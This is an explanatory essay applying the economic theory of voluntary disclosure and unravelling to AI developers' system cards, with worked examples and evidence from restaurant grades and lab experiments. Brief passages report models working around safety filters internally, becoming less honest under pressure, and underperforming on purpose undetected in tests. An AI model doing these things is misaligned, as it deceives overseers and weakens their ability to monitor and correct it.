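# Voluntary disclosure by AI developers, and when it spreads or collapses

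## What outsiders know about AI models, and two meanings of "unravel"

Voluntary disclosure means that a firm publishes information about itself or its products that no law requires it to publish. Economists have studied it mostly in markets for goods and company shares, where sellers know the quality of what they sell, buyers don't, and sellers decide how much to tell them. The developers of large AI models are in much the same position. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors build foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and used for many purposes, from chatbots to coding tools. Anyone can ask such a model a question and judge the answer, but outsiders don't know what went into the model, or what its makers found when they tried to make it misbehave, unless the company publishes that information.

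### Data, compute and test results

Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released that September, describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It also names Anthropic's web crawler, ClaudeBot, and explains that the crawler identifies itself and skips pages behind a password. A website's owner can therefore check the server logs to see whether ClaudeBot visited. The owner cannot see whether the pages passed Anthropic's filtering, how much of the mix they made up, or what the private datasets contain, all of which Anthropic is in a position to know.

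Training compute is the number of calculations a developer runs to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, along with an estimate of the electricity used. The total is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, times the duration of the run. For example, a thousand hypothetical chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that peak, would take about 17 days to reach AI21's figure. Anyone who learns the total can use it to roughly estimate the cost of training.

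Outsiders have some information about how developers use computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of the largest developers use for research, training and running finished models. But these estimates cover whole companies, and only the developer knows the exact figure for any one model.

Developers run safety tests to check a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving its users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI labels "Critical", which means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Outsiders could discover some of this by testing the released product, but they would miss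 much of it, because developers also test versions that the public never gets and monitor how their models behave inside the company. Anthropic, for example, found rare cases of its model working around safety filters during internal use, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored.

When a developer keeps such results to itself, outsiders may know only that the results exist. This happened in April 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's newest model. Fortune (2025) reported that a Google spokesperson had said the model was tested before release and had promised documentation, but that a week later Google had still published none. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had publicly pledged to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. It published the documentation later in 2025.

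### Who wants to know

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) draw on long experience of sustainability reporting to argue that no single report can serve all of an AI developer's audiences, because investors, governments, campaigners and researchers each have different decisions to make. A benchmark score may help a customer choose a model but mean very little to a shareholder. The problem goes beyond format, because some readers want to use the information against the company that publishes it.

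Customers are the simple case because they want to know whether a model will do the job reliably and without causing harm, and a developer with strong results gains by disclosing them. Economic theory starts from this relationship between developer and customer.

Investors want to know what could raise or lower the value of their shares. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that this discussion of risks makes up about 30 per cent of the filing. Harms to other people appear there as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti has an interest in the matter, having helped to assemble a public register of AI harms and called for companies to file a second statement about them, but this is a fair description of what a prospectus is for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic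 Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, which gives investors a good idea of future bills but reveals very little about how many calculations went into a particular model. Still, facts that a company publishes for investors can reach other people. Epoch AI took its figures for the research and development compute spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents for their Hong Kong stock-market listings of January 2026.

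Governments need to know how AI affects society and which companies their rules should cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, notes that lawmakers can set the threshold for a rule in FLOP or in numbers of users. A regulator that picks FLOP needs the kind of figure that AI21 gave.

Researchers want enough detail to repeat a test. They also want to see the training data, because a model trained on the test questions may score well from memory. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores large AI developers out of 100 each year on what they disclose, found that no company adequately reported the overlap between its training data and test questions.

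Copyright holders also want to see this data, to learn whether a developer used their work. Researchers can use a list of datasets to check a test score, and authors' lawyers can use it to look for their clients' books. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright suit by book authors.

Rivals would also like to know how a competitor built its model. Anthropic's terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in an earlier Anthropic system card in which the company went further, announcing that it had made Claude less effective at requests aimed at building frontier language models. Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Whether or not that reason is convincing, a company this careful about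 what competitors can learn from its product is unlikely to publish detailed instructions for building it.

A public document reaches all of these readers at once. A developer cannot publish its training data for researchers without also showing it to litigants, or its compute figure for customers without also showing it to rivals. Even general openness has this problem. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

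Developers can avoid public disclosure by choosing who receives the information. The non-profit Partnership on AI observes in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that developers increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern private disclosure. Private reporting may satisfy a regulator, but it tells customers, independent researchers and authors nothing new.

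### Where developers publish

The main document is the system card or model card (developers use the two names loosely), in which a developer describes a model and its test results at release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) opens by stating that its purpose is to provide "essential information", including known limitations, measures against harm, and safety performance. Some cards are as long as books, and the one in which Willison found the passage about competing models has 319 pages. Developers can also revise a card after release. OpenAI publishes the Astra card as a web page with a change log, and amended it on three dates in September 2026, once to correct health-benchmark scores after finding a mistake in how it had set up the test.

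A technical report is closer to a scientific paper. It usually describes how a developer built a model or family of models and how they perform. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for instance, compares the models in that family on capability and cost.

A safety framework is a standing policy, written ahead of any particular model, in which a company sets out which abilities it would consider dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers publish results under these policies, either in the system card or separately. In a separate publication for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described how the model might help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and called its estimates of the expected harm "highly uncertain".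 Some of this publishing is no longer purely voluntary, because new rules in California and the European Union cover parts of it.

These documents cover the three kinds of information very unevenly. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages but describes the training data in one paragraph. OpenAI gives Astra's training data a single sentence, saying that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Neither company includes a compute figure in that part of its card. The companies are also under little pressure to improve the wording. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 two months later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, compared the summary of its training with those in earlier cards and found no meaningful differences.

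Asking directly does not always help either. The *Google Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), contains Google's answers for the transparency index and the index team's scores. Asked how it acquires training data, Google replied that it used "most of these industry methods" and listed types of content, such as web documents, code and video. The team gave this 0 and marked it "Not disclosed". The answer is presumably true and looks like a disclosure, but a reader cannot tell from it which methods Google used.

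Safety results fill most of the remaining pages, and some of them are unflattering. Anthropic reports that its model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it, and that in adversarial tests it could underperform on purpose without being detected. A company bent on hiding bad news would have left these results out. Results are harder to compare between companies. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that developers often run different tests, and that even on a shared benchmark they may use different versions or settings.

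### Unravelling and collapse

In ordinary English, something unravels when it falls apart. Wan and colleagues report that the average score on their index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and a journalist might well describe this as transparency in AI unravelling.

An economist would take that sentence to mean the opposite, because in the economic theory of disclosure, it is firms' silence that unravels. Suppose every firm can prove how good its product is, and buyers know this. The firm with the best product has a strong reason to prove it. Once it does, buyers think a little less of the firms that have kept quiet, which gives the best of those firms a reason to disclose too. The process repeats until nearly every firm has disclosed, even those with mediocre products, because buyers would otherwise assume something worse.

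**Unravelling** is the process in which firms with good news disclose it and audiences conclude that silent firms have something bad to hide, which pushes almost every firm to disclose. That conclusion is called the **sceptical inference**. **Collapse** is the opposite outcome, in which developers that used to disclose, or could, all stay silent and none of them suffers much for it. The journalist's sentence describes a collapse.

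The two differ in how much a developer suffers for staying silent. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 and, according to Wan and colleagues, no longer did so in 2025. If customers had concluded that the new figure must be embarrassing, and other developers had rushed to publish theirs to avoid the same suspicion, that would have been unravelling. If nobody minded, and others felt free to withhold their figures as well, it would be a step towards collapse. The withdrawal alone does not show which of these happened, because that depends on how the audience reacted.

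The answer may also differ by type of information. An industry can publish nearly all its safety results while keeping nearly all its training data secret. And when disclosure rises because of a mandate, meaning a legal duty to publish, the rise is not evidence of unravelling, because the firms had no choice.

Developers say little about their training data, even though AI seems to have the right conditions for unravelling. Developers have the facts, their customers and investors have a great deal of money at stake and good reason to ask, and a compute figure takes up one line. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that the industry had not settled on any norms for transparency and that there was "systemic opacity in key areas", including how developers acquire data, keep their models safe and secure, and test before release. The system cards of late 2026 are long, and in places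 frank about safety, security and testing, but they offer only a sentence or a paragraph on training data. Developers mostly stay silent, although if audiences drew the sceptical inference, that silence would be costing them sales or investment and they could easily stop the loss by disclosing more.

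## Why silence should unravel when claims can be checked

Two economists published the argument behind the sceptical inference within months of each other. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with a bad product could fool buyers by saying nothing about it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, asked what a customer should infer when a salesman chooses which facts to mention. Both concluded that a seller who cannot lie gains nothing by keeping quiet, and Milgrom noted that his proof was essentially the one in an earlier draft of Grossman's paper.

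In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, known as "lemons". Every car then sells for the same price, which the owners of good cars find too low, so they keep their cars and mostly lemons are left on sale. Grossman and Milgrom later changed one feature of this market by letting the owner of a good car prove that it is good.

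### Five developers

Suppose five AI developers each know the safety level of their own model. The levels are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, where higher is safer. Publishing costs nothing, and buyers can check whatever a developer publishes, so a developer can withhold its level but not inflate it. Buyers know that these five levels exist but not which developer has which. They pay a developer exactly its level if it publishes, and the average level of all the silent developers if it doesn't.

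If nobody publishes, buyers pay everyone 60. The developers at 80 and 100 can do better than that by publishing, so they do. Now only 20, 40 and 60 are silent, and their average is 40. The developer at 60 had nothing to gain from publishing while silence was worth 60, but silence is now worth only 40, so it publishes too. The process runs on to the bottom:

| Developers still silent | What buyers pay a silent developer | Who publishes next |
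| --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | nobody |

The developer at 20 never publishes anything, and it makes no difference, because buyers can work out its level from its silence.

The developer at 40 publishes even though its model is well below average, because "good news" in this theory means any news better than what the audience would otherwise assume.

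Unravelling also redistributes money among developers. Buyers pay 300 in total whether every developer stays silent (five times 60) or every level is disclosed. With full disclosure, the developers at 80 and 100 gain 20 and 40, those at 40 and 20 lose 20 and 40, and the one at 60 breaks even. The two weakest developers would therefore welcome a pact of silence, but the two strongest would refuse, and without them the pact is worth very little to the others.

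### One seller is enough

Buyers who understand the situation can work through every step in the table on the first day, so the announcements need not come one after another. The argument also doesn't need five developers. Grossman thought the result fairly obvious for a competitive market, where good sellers will always want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. He was more interested in a single seller with a new product, because buyers know least about new products and have no rival's statement to compare with the seller's claims.

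His example is a man selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The label can be vague, such as "at least three", but it can't be false. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. A box labelled "at least six" must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. Buyers should assume the lowest number consistent with the label, and a seller who knows this may as well write the true number.

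Grossman generalizes this by treating every statement as a set of possible qualities that must include the true one. Silence counts as the set of all possible qualities. If a developer says its model's safety level is "between 40 and 80", buyers will assume it is 40.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a developer would make the same vague statement whether its level was 40 or 80, and buyers think the two equally likely. Buyers who hear the statement will then pay no more than 60. But a developer at 80 could have proved its level and received 80, so it would not have made the vague statement. The same reasoning applies to any two levels, so no two can share a statement, and buyers can infer a developer's level from whatever it publishes, including nothing.

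Grossman chose assumptions that make this result harder to reach. His seller has no long-term relationship with buyers and no reputation to protect, and the buyers have no past experience of how sellers with good or bad products behave. They judge the product by asking which kind of seller would find it worthwhile to say so little. In AI, a handful of companies release new models every few months, but neither the small number of developers nor the novelty of their products can explain their silence, because the theorem already allows for both.

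Milgrom's version is a game between a salesman and a customer. The salesman knows several facts about the product and can report or hide each one, but he can't misreport any. He earns a commission on every unit, and the customer buys more the better she expects the product to be. Economists now call this a persuasion game, which Milgrom (2008) defines in his survey *What the Seller Won't Tell You* as one in which sellers try to influence buyers by giving them verifiable information.

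In his proof, the salesman can always report everything, so he reports less only if that leaves the customer with an estimate at least as high as the full facts would. But a rational customer's estimates must be right on average across all the products the salesman might have had. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average must always be right. In the example, each developer is paid at least its own level, the levels add up to 300, and rational buyers pay 300 in total, so no developer can be paid more than its level.

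Milgrom had to rule out an outcome in which the customer ignores everything the salesman tells her and the salesman, knowing this, tells her nothing useful. Neither can gain by changing course alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Milgrom found it unnatural, since a customer about to spend money would hardly ignore proof, and he used a stricter definition of equilibrium that requires her to take every report into account. That requirement seems right for someone buying a car but less clearly right for AI customers, many of whom probably never open a system card. The outcome Milgrom excluded looks a lot like a collapse of disclosure.

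### The disclosure threshold

The same result holds when quality can take any value in a range. Call the quality of a developer's model x, and suppose that developers publish if x is at or above some threshold t and stay silent if it is below. A developer that publishes receives x. A silent one receives the average of all qualities below the threshold, which mathematicians write as E[x | x < t], the expected value of x given that x is less than t. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two, so

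t = E[x | x < t].

But the average of numbers that are all below t is itself below t, so the equation can't hold anywhere inside the range. The threshold must fall to the lowest possible quality, where no developers are left below it to average.

For example, if quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average below a threshold t is t/2, which equals t only when t is zero. If only developers above 50 publish, buyers value a silent developer at 25, so everyone between 25 and 50 wants to publish too. That lowers the threshold to 25 and the value of silence to 12.5, and both keep falling toward zero.

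*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adds a cost of disclosing, c, to this condition. It finds that the market pays a silent firm a price P = E[x | x < P + c]. When c is zero, this is the equation above. When c is positive, a firm at the old threshold would lose by disclosing, so the price of a silent firm can settle above the lowest possible value. The paper shows that full disclosure can still survive a positive cost if disastrously bad values are common enough, because being suspected of having one is then worse than the cost of disclosing. It also allows the cost to be infinite, which covers a firm that has no information to disclose.

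### What the argument assumes

If the theorem held for everything buyers care about, a disclosure mandate would have little point, and Grossman drew that conclusion for cases where disclosure is free. He also argued that a broad mandate could do harm. A disappointed buyer can always sue and claim that the seller hid something, so a nervous seller publishes an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and buyers can no longer pick out the facts that distinguish a good product from a bad one. The longest system cards may have this problem. But Grossman urged "extreme caution" about the policy conclusion, because the theorem fails once disclosure has a cost.

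In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) review disclosure in markets from restaurants to health insurance and observe that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, because sellers disclose selectively, bury or delay bad news, or make their products hard to understand. They consider these problems central to AI, where a supplier can advertise its best benchmarks and play down limitations and safety risks.

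The theorem makes five main assumptions:

- The information exists, and the audience knows that it exists.
- Outsiders can check what the firm publishes.
- Publishing is free.
- The audience draws the sceptical inference from silence.
- Every audience prefers the same direction, so that what is good news to one is good news to all.

In both 1981 papers, sellers have the information and buyers know that they do. Milgrom even assumed that customers could check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he acknowledged was an extreme case. He suggested that later work could make the number of facts a seller knows random and impossible to verify. A developer whose model scored 20 could then stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test. Milgrom's survey also discusses whether sellers who pay for their own tests will run too few or too many.

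Buyers also have to know what to ask for. Grossman pointed out that when only a few specific facts matter, a buyer can ask for them, and a refusal is revealing. He thought disclosure laws made most sense for something like a house, which can have so many hidden defects that the buyer doesn't know where to begin. Any customer of an AI developer can ask how much training compute it used, but very few would think to ask whether the model has tried to get around safety filters inside the company that made it, as Anthropic found its own model had done on rare occasions. Customers who don't think to ask won't draw conclusions from the developer's silence.

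A cost of publishing can stop the process partway. Suppose each of the five developers loses 15 by publishing, perhaps because rivals learn from what it reveals. The developers at 60, 80 and 100 still publish. The developer at 40 would get 25 by publishing and 30 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and buyers can't tell it from the developer at 20.

Buyers' scepticism about silence matters just as much. If buyers never revise their opinion of silent developers and keep paying them 60 whoever has published, the developers at 80 and 100 still publish, but disclosure stops there. Those at 20 and 40 keep collecting 60, so buyers overpay for both. The theorem therefore depends on buyers noticing what is missing and working out why, and experiments can test whether real people do this.

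Even well-informed buyers may not reward a good product as fully as the theory assumes. Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants worked through three tasks and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. When participants saw only each system's accuracy, they avoided most of the bad systems but did not use AI more often overall. When the experimenters also revealed the quality of each system's data, in the condition with the most bad systems, participants delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. They earned about 20 per cent less than they would have by always delegating. The experimenters decided what to reveal, so the study does not test unravelling itself. It suggests, however, that a developer that proves its model is good may gain fewer customers than it deserves, which would weaken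 the incentive that starts unravelling.

Buyers also have limited time. Milgrom analyzed the case where a customer can take in only some of the facts, such as three out of ten test scores. The salesman then reports the three best. A sensible customer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but she can't tell how much worse they are. Some information is lost even though the salesman has told no lies and the customer has made no mistakes. A developer that publishes everything in a 319-page system card can still leave most of its customers in this position.

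The assumption that all audiences want the same thing is easy to overlook because both papers have only one kind of buyer. Grossman recognised that buyers with different budgets and risk tolerances could be a problem, since a monopolist might use vagueness to charge some of them more, but he thought occasional price cuts would achieve this better. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, returns to Milgrom's game with a much wider range of audience preferences and identifies the conditions under which the classic result still holds.

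A more serious problem arises when one audience penalises what another rewards. Suppose the five numbers now measure how much a developer's model learned from published books. Customers like a high number because they expect a more knowledgeable model, but authors' lawyers use it to decide whom to sue. Suppose the developer at 100 would lose 50 in court if it published, and the others face no such risk. The developer at 80 publishes, which leaves an average of 55 among the silent, and then the developer at 60 publishes. Those at 20, 40 and 100 are left, with an average of about 53. The developer at 100 would keep only 50 if it published, so it stays silent. The two weakest are then better off silent as well, and even the developer at 20 receives about 53 as long as the legal risk remains. Customers can't treat silence as a sign of a poor model, because one of the silent developers has the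 best model.

### Cheap talk

The remaining assumption is that outsiders can check what a firm publishes. Suppose the five developers could offer only what economists call **cheap talk**, meaning statements that are free to make, don't commit the speaker to anything and can't be checked. All five would claim a level of 100, so buyers would learn nothing from the claim and would pay everyone 60. A developer that was at 100 would get the same price as the rest, and it would leave the market if 60 did not cover its costs. This is Akerlof's problem, and Grossman confirmed that it returns when sellers have neither checkable claims nor some substitute for them.

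Grossman illustrated the difference between checkable and uncheckable claims with a doctor. A patient can check which medical school the doctor went to, how he ranked in his class and how many malpractice suits he faces. The claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is useless, mainly because "best" is too vague to test. OpenAI's statement that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" has the same weakness, since almost any collection of data could be called diverse. A FLOP figure is specific enough to be wrong, even if outsiders would find it hard to verify.

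A claim does not have to be checkable on the spot, as long as a lie would eventually hurt the seller. Grossman's example is a diamond seller who states the weight in writing and takes the stone back if an independent party finds that it weighs less. Milgrom mentions product demonstrations and laws against false advertising. Grossman argues that where such a guarantee is available, buyers will assume that a seller who makes a claim without one is lying, and will treat the claim as if the seller had said nothing. The transparency index team similarly scored Google's answer about "most of these industry methods" as not disclosed.

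Cheap talk can carry information when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing, as the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. In a standard version of their model, a listener has to estimate a number between 0 and 100, and an adviser who knows the number wants the estimate to be 5 points too high. The listener can't believe an exact figure, because the adviser would exaggerate it. She can believe that the number is low (below about 13), middling (up to about 47) or high, but nothing more precise. The more the adviser wants to exaggerate, the fewer ranges the listener can tell apart, and at a bias of 25 points she learns nothing from the adviser. A developer selling a model generally wants buyers to think as well of it as possible, which puts it far beyond that limit.

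Even a seller's boasts can tell buyers something, though, if they involve a comparison. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2014), in *Persuasive Puffery*, model the vague praise in advertisements as cheap talk and find that it can make rational buyers more likely to buy. A seller that boasts about one feature passes up the chance to boast about another, so buyers learn something about where the product is strongest. For example, a developer that markets its model as the careful one is probably not offering the fastest. But this reveals only relative strengths, so buyers still don't know whether the model is careful enough.

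Grossman proposed warranties as a substitute for checkable claims. A car maker may be unable to prove that it built a car well, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down, and promising to pay for breakdowns costs a maker of good cars less than a maker of bad ones. Likewise, instead of describing past cases at length, a lawyer can propose a fee of $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. Unravelling then applies to warranties. If a seller offers less than full cover, buyers conclude that the product is worse than it looks and refuse to buy, so even a monopolist ends up offering full cover.

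Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common, and remarked that he could buy theft insurance but not from the company that sold him a burglar alarm. His basic model assumes that the buyer has no influence over whether the product fails. This is roughly true of a car engine but not of a chatbot, whose answers depend on what the user types. A developer that promised to pay for every harmful answer would also have to pay for answers that users had worked hard to provoke.

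## Whether audiences treat silence as bad news

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that buyers treat silence as bad news, but neither tested it. Nearly thirty years later, Dranove and Jin's survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) still put first on its list of theoretical questions why sellers don't voluntarily disclose everything. Market data alone rarely answer this, because a firm that stays silent to avoid the cost of publishing looks the same as one whose customers don't hold silence against it. A laboratory experiment can remove the cost and test whether sellers still stay silent.

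### A game with five numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a two-player game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. The sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the receiver or leaves the report blank. Showing it is free, and the sender cannot show a false number. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. This is nearly the same situation as that of the five developers with safety levels from 20 to 100, so every sender with a 2 or more should show it, and a receiver who sees a blank should guess 1.

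In the experiment, senders showed their high numbers and hid their low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw a blank. The experimenters also asked both sides what they expected. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected high guesses withheld more. Receivers acted on their beliefs too, so they guessed too high because they misjudged what a blank meant.

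Receivers don't have to overestimate hidden numbers by much to stop unravelling. Suppose they guess 2.2 when they see a blank. A sender with a 3 shows it, but a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. The blanks then come equally from 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so receivers guess 0.7 too high on average. As long as they keep guessing 2.2, no sender has a reason to change. If they lowered their guess to 1.5, senders with a 2 would start showing it, and only senders with a 1 would still leave a blank.

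Jin and colleagues report that people lacked scepticism about silence when they did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they keep finding out what was withheld. A column at VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

How well this carries over to AI depends on the kind of information. A customer who uses a model every day soon finds out whether it is reliable, and may come to distrust a developer that advertised no reliability figures. That customer will probably never learn what a developer left out about its training data, or may learn it years later from a lawsuit. If people learn scepticism from feedback, they should be most sceptical of silence about the qualities they experience for themselves, where they need disclosure least.

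In one respect, the laboratory experiments probably overstate how well real audiences interpret silence. Receivers knew that the sender had a number and had chosen not to show it, whereas few customers of an AI company know which facts it could have published. But a company about to spend millions on a model has far more reason to think hard than a volunteer playing for small sums.

### Grade cards in restaurant windows

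Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades created something like a field version of the game in 1998. The previous November, a local television station had used hidden cameras to show unsanitary restaurant kitchens, and within a month the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their grades. From 16 January 1998, inspectors issued a card after every inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, and only the score for anything lower. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to adopt the rule. In a city that had not adopted it, a restaurant got the same card but could choose whether to display it.

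Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection records to confidential sales-tax data. Before the cards existed, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards it did, but the response depended on whether the city required the card:

| Grade | Change in revenue where display was compulsory | Change in revenue where display was voluntary |
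| --- | --- | --- |
| A | up 5.7% | up 3.3% |
| B | up 0.7% | not distinguishable from A |
| C | down 1% | not distinguishable from A |

For an average restaurant, a 5.7 per cent rise in revenue meant nearly $15,000 a year. In cities where posting was compulsory, diners clearly read the cards and cared about the grades. In the voluntary cities, a B restaurant could hide its card. If diners had assumed that a missing card meant a lower grade, the restaurant should have lost business to nearby A restaurants, but the revenue figures show no such loss.

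Jin and Leslie suggest that press coverage misled diners by stressing that display was compulsory without explaining that many cities left it optional. A diner who saw no card could therefore suppose that the inspector had not come yet, which was true of many restaurants in early 1998. Restaurants could use this assumption to hide poor grades. An AI developer that publishes no result for a dangerous ability may benefit in the same way, since readers can suppose that it has not finished its tests or that the model is too weak to need testing.

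The explanation is still a guess, because the study has data on inspections, revenue and hospital admissions but not on which restaurants put their cards up. Another result points mildly the other way. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points under compulsory display and by 3.25 under voluntary display, and a gap that small would be expected if most restaurants disclosed without being required to and cleaned their kitchens accordingly. But by the end of 1998 cities with 80 per cent of the restaurants had made display compulsory, so owners elsewhere may have been preparing for the same rule. Jin and Leslie decline to treat the scores as strong evidence for or against unravelling, which seems right.

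The study is best known for a different finding, that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined that finding using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, and found that it does not hold up. This criticism concerns illness, not the revenue figures, which come from separate tax records and are the relevant evidence on how diners interpret a missing card.

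Even so, the cards were easier to use than most disclosures. Leslie said in remarks published by UCLA that "consumers don't have to work to acquire this information," since diners see the grade before they decide whether to go in.

### Fat content and missing labels

Salad dressing is a cleaner case of disclosure that started to unravel and then stopped. American food makers could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made them compulsory on most foods in 1994. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios 2000) compared labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the law took effect. Under the voluntary system, every low-fat dressing carried a label, but most higher-fat dressings did not.

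The first half of that result is what the theory predicts, since makers of low-fat dressing had good news and printed it voluntarily. But Mathios also found that the fattest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels. Fully sceptical shoppers would have learned very little from those labels, because they could already have treated a missing label as a sign of fat. The Oklahoma Cooperative Extension Service's *A Market Evaluation of Salad Dressings*, reporting the research second-hand, puts the fall for high-fat dressings at roughly 5 per cent.

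This doesn't prove that shoppers were naive. Unlabelled dressings varied in fat, so a shopper who correctly assumed that an unlabelled bottle was about as fatty as the average unlabelled bottle would still have moved away from the fattest ones once the labels appeared. But that shopper would not have bought less of the unlabelled group as a whole. The fall is therefore evidence of weak scepticism only to the extent that it went beyond switching among the previously unlabelled dressings, and a single figure for "high-fat" dressings can't show whether it did. The labels may also have reminded people of something they already half knew.

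Some shoppers buy the full-fat version because it tastes better, and according to the Oklahoma fact sheet, American consumers have come to prefer a smaller amount of it to the low-fat substitute. A maker who serves those shoppers has less reason to worry if a missing label suggests that the product is high in fat.

### How many customers understand

In 2003 the economists Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty offered an explanation for why firms stay silent that doesn't assume customers are generally gullible. In their model, only some customers can understand what a firm discloses. The others respond the same way to good and bad test reports because they can't tell them apart, so only the customers who understand a good report reward the firm for it. They concluded that if too few customers understand a disclosure, firms may not make it voluntarily.

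In a simplified version, the five developers with levels of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 each pay 6 to publish. A share of customers reads what developers publish and treats silence as bad news. The rest never look and pay every developer 60.

| Customers who read and draw the inference | Developers that publish |
| --- | --- |
| All | 40, 60, 80 and 100 |
| Half | 60, 80 and 100 |
| One in ten | none |

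If one customer in ten reads disclosures, the developer with the best model, at 100, could raise its price by 40 for only a tenth of its customers. The average gain of 4 is less than the disclosure cost of 6, so even this developer stays silent. If every customer read disclosures, the same cost would stop only the weakest developer from disclosing.

If publishing were free, the customers who never look would not reduce disclosure. They pay 60 whether or not a developer publishes, so developers would decide based only on the customers who do look, and disclosure would spread as in the original theory. Inattention matters because it reduces the reward for disclosure below an ordinary cost, such as a lawyer's time.

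Customers who look but don't treat silence as bad news are a bigger obstacle, and they resemble the receivers in the laboratory. Suppose some customers read any figure that a developer publishes but credit a silent developer with 60. If the developers at 20 and 40 are both silent, sceptical customers value each at 30, the average of the two. By publishing, the developer at 40 would gain 10 from each sceptical customer and lose 20 from each credulous one. Even if publishing is free, it publishes only if the sceptics outnumber the credulous by more than two to one.

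### A market for AI lemons

The experiment closest to AI is the delegation study by Erlei and colleagues, which also included groups that learned nothing about the quality of the systems on offer. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions, alone or with an AI system's help, about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. A good system was right 90 per cent of the time and a bad one, or "lemon", 15 per cent. Earlier research suggested that unaided people would be right about 55 per cent of the time.

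The experimenters varied the number of lemons among the ten systems (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy score. Good systems always had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, which had poor data, much like a model that does well on a benchmark but badly on real cases. Full disclosure added the quality of the data, which identified every lemon. The researchers tested full disclosure only with nine lemons, and with 30 participants instead of the 50 in each other group.

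Participants who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve much over the 30 rounds, even though they learned after every decision whether it had been correct. This feedback was less direct than finding out what a particular blank had hidden, and they learned less from it. In the worst market, a blind pick would be right less than a quarter of the time, yet participants across the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups still handed about a third of their decisions to an AI.

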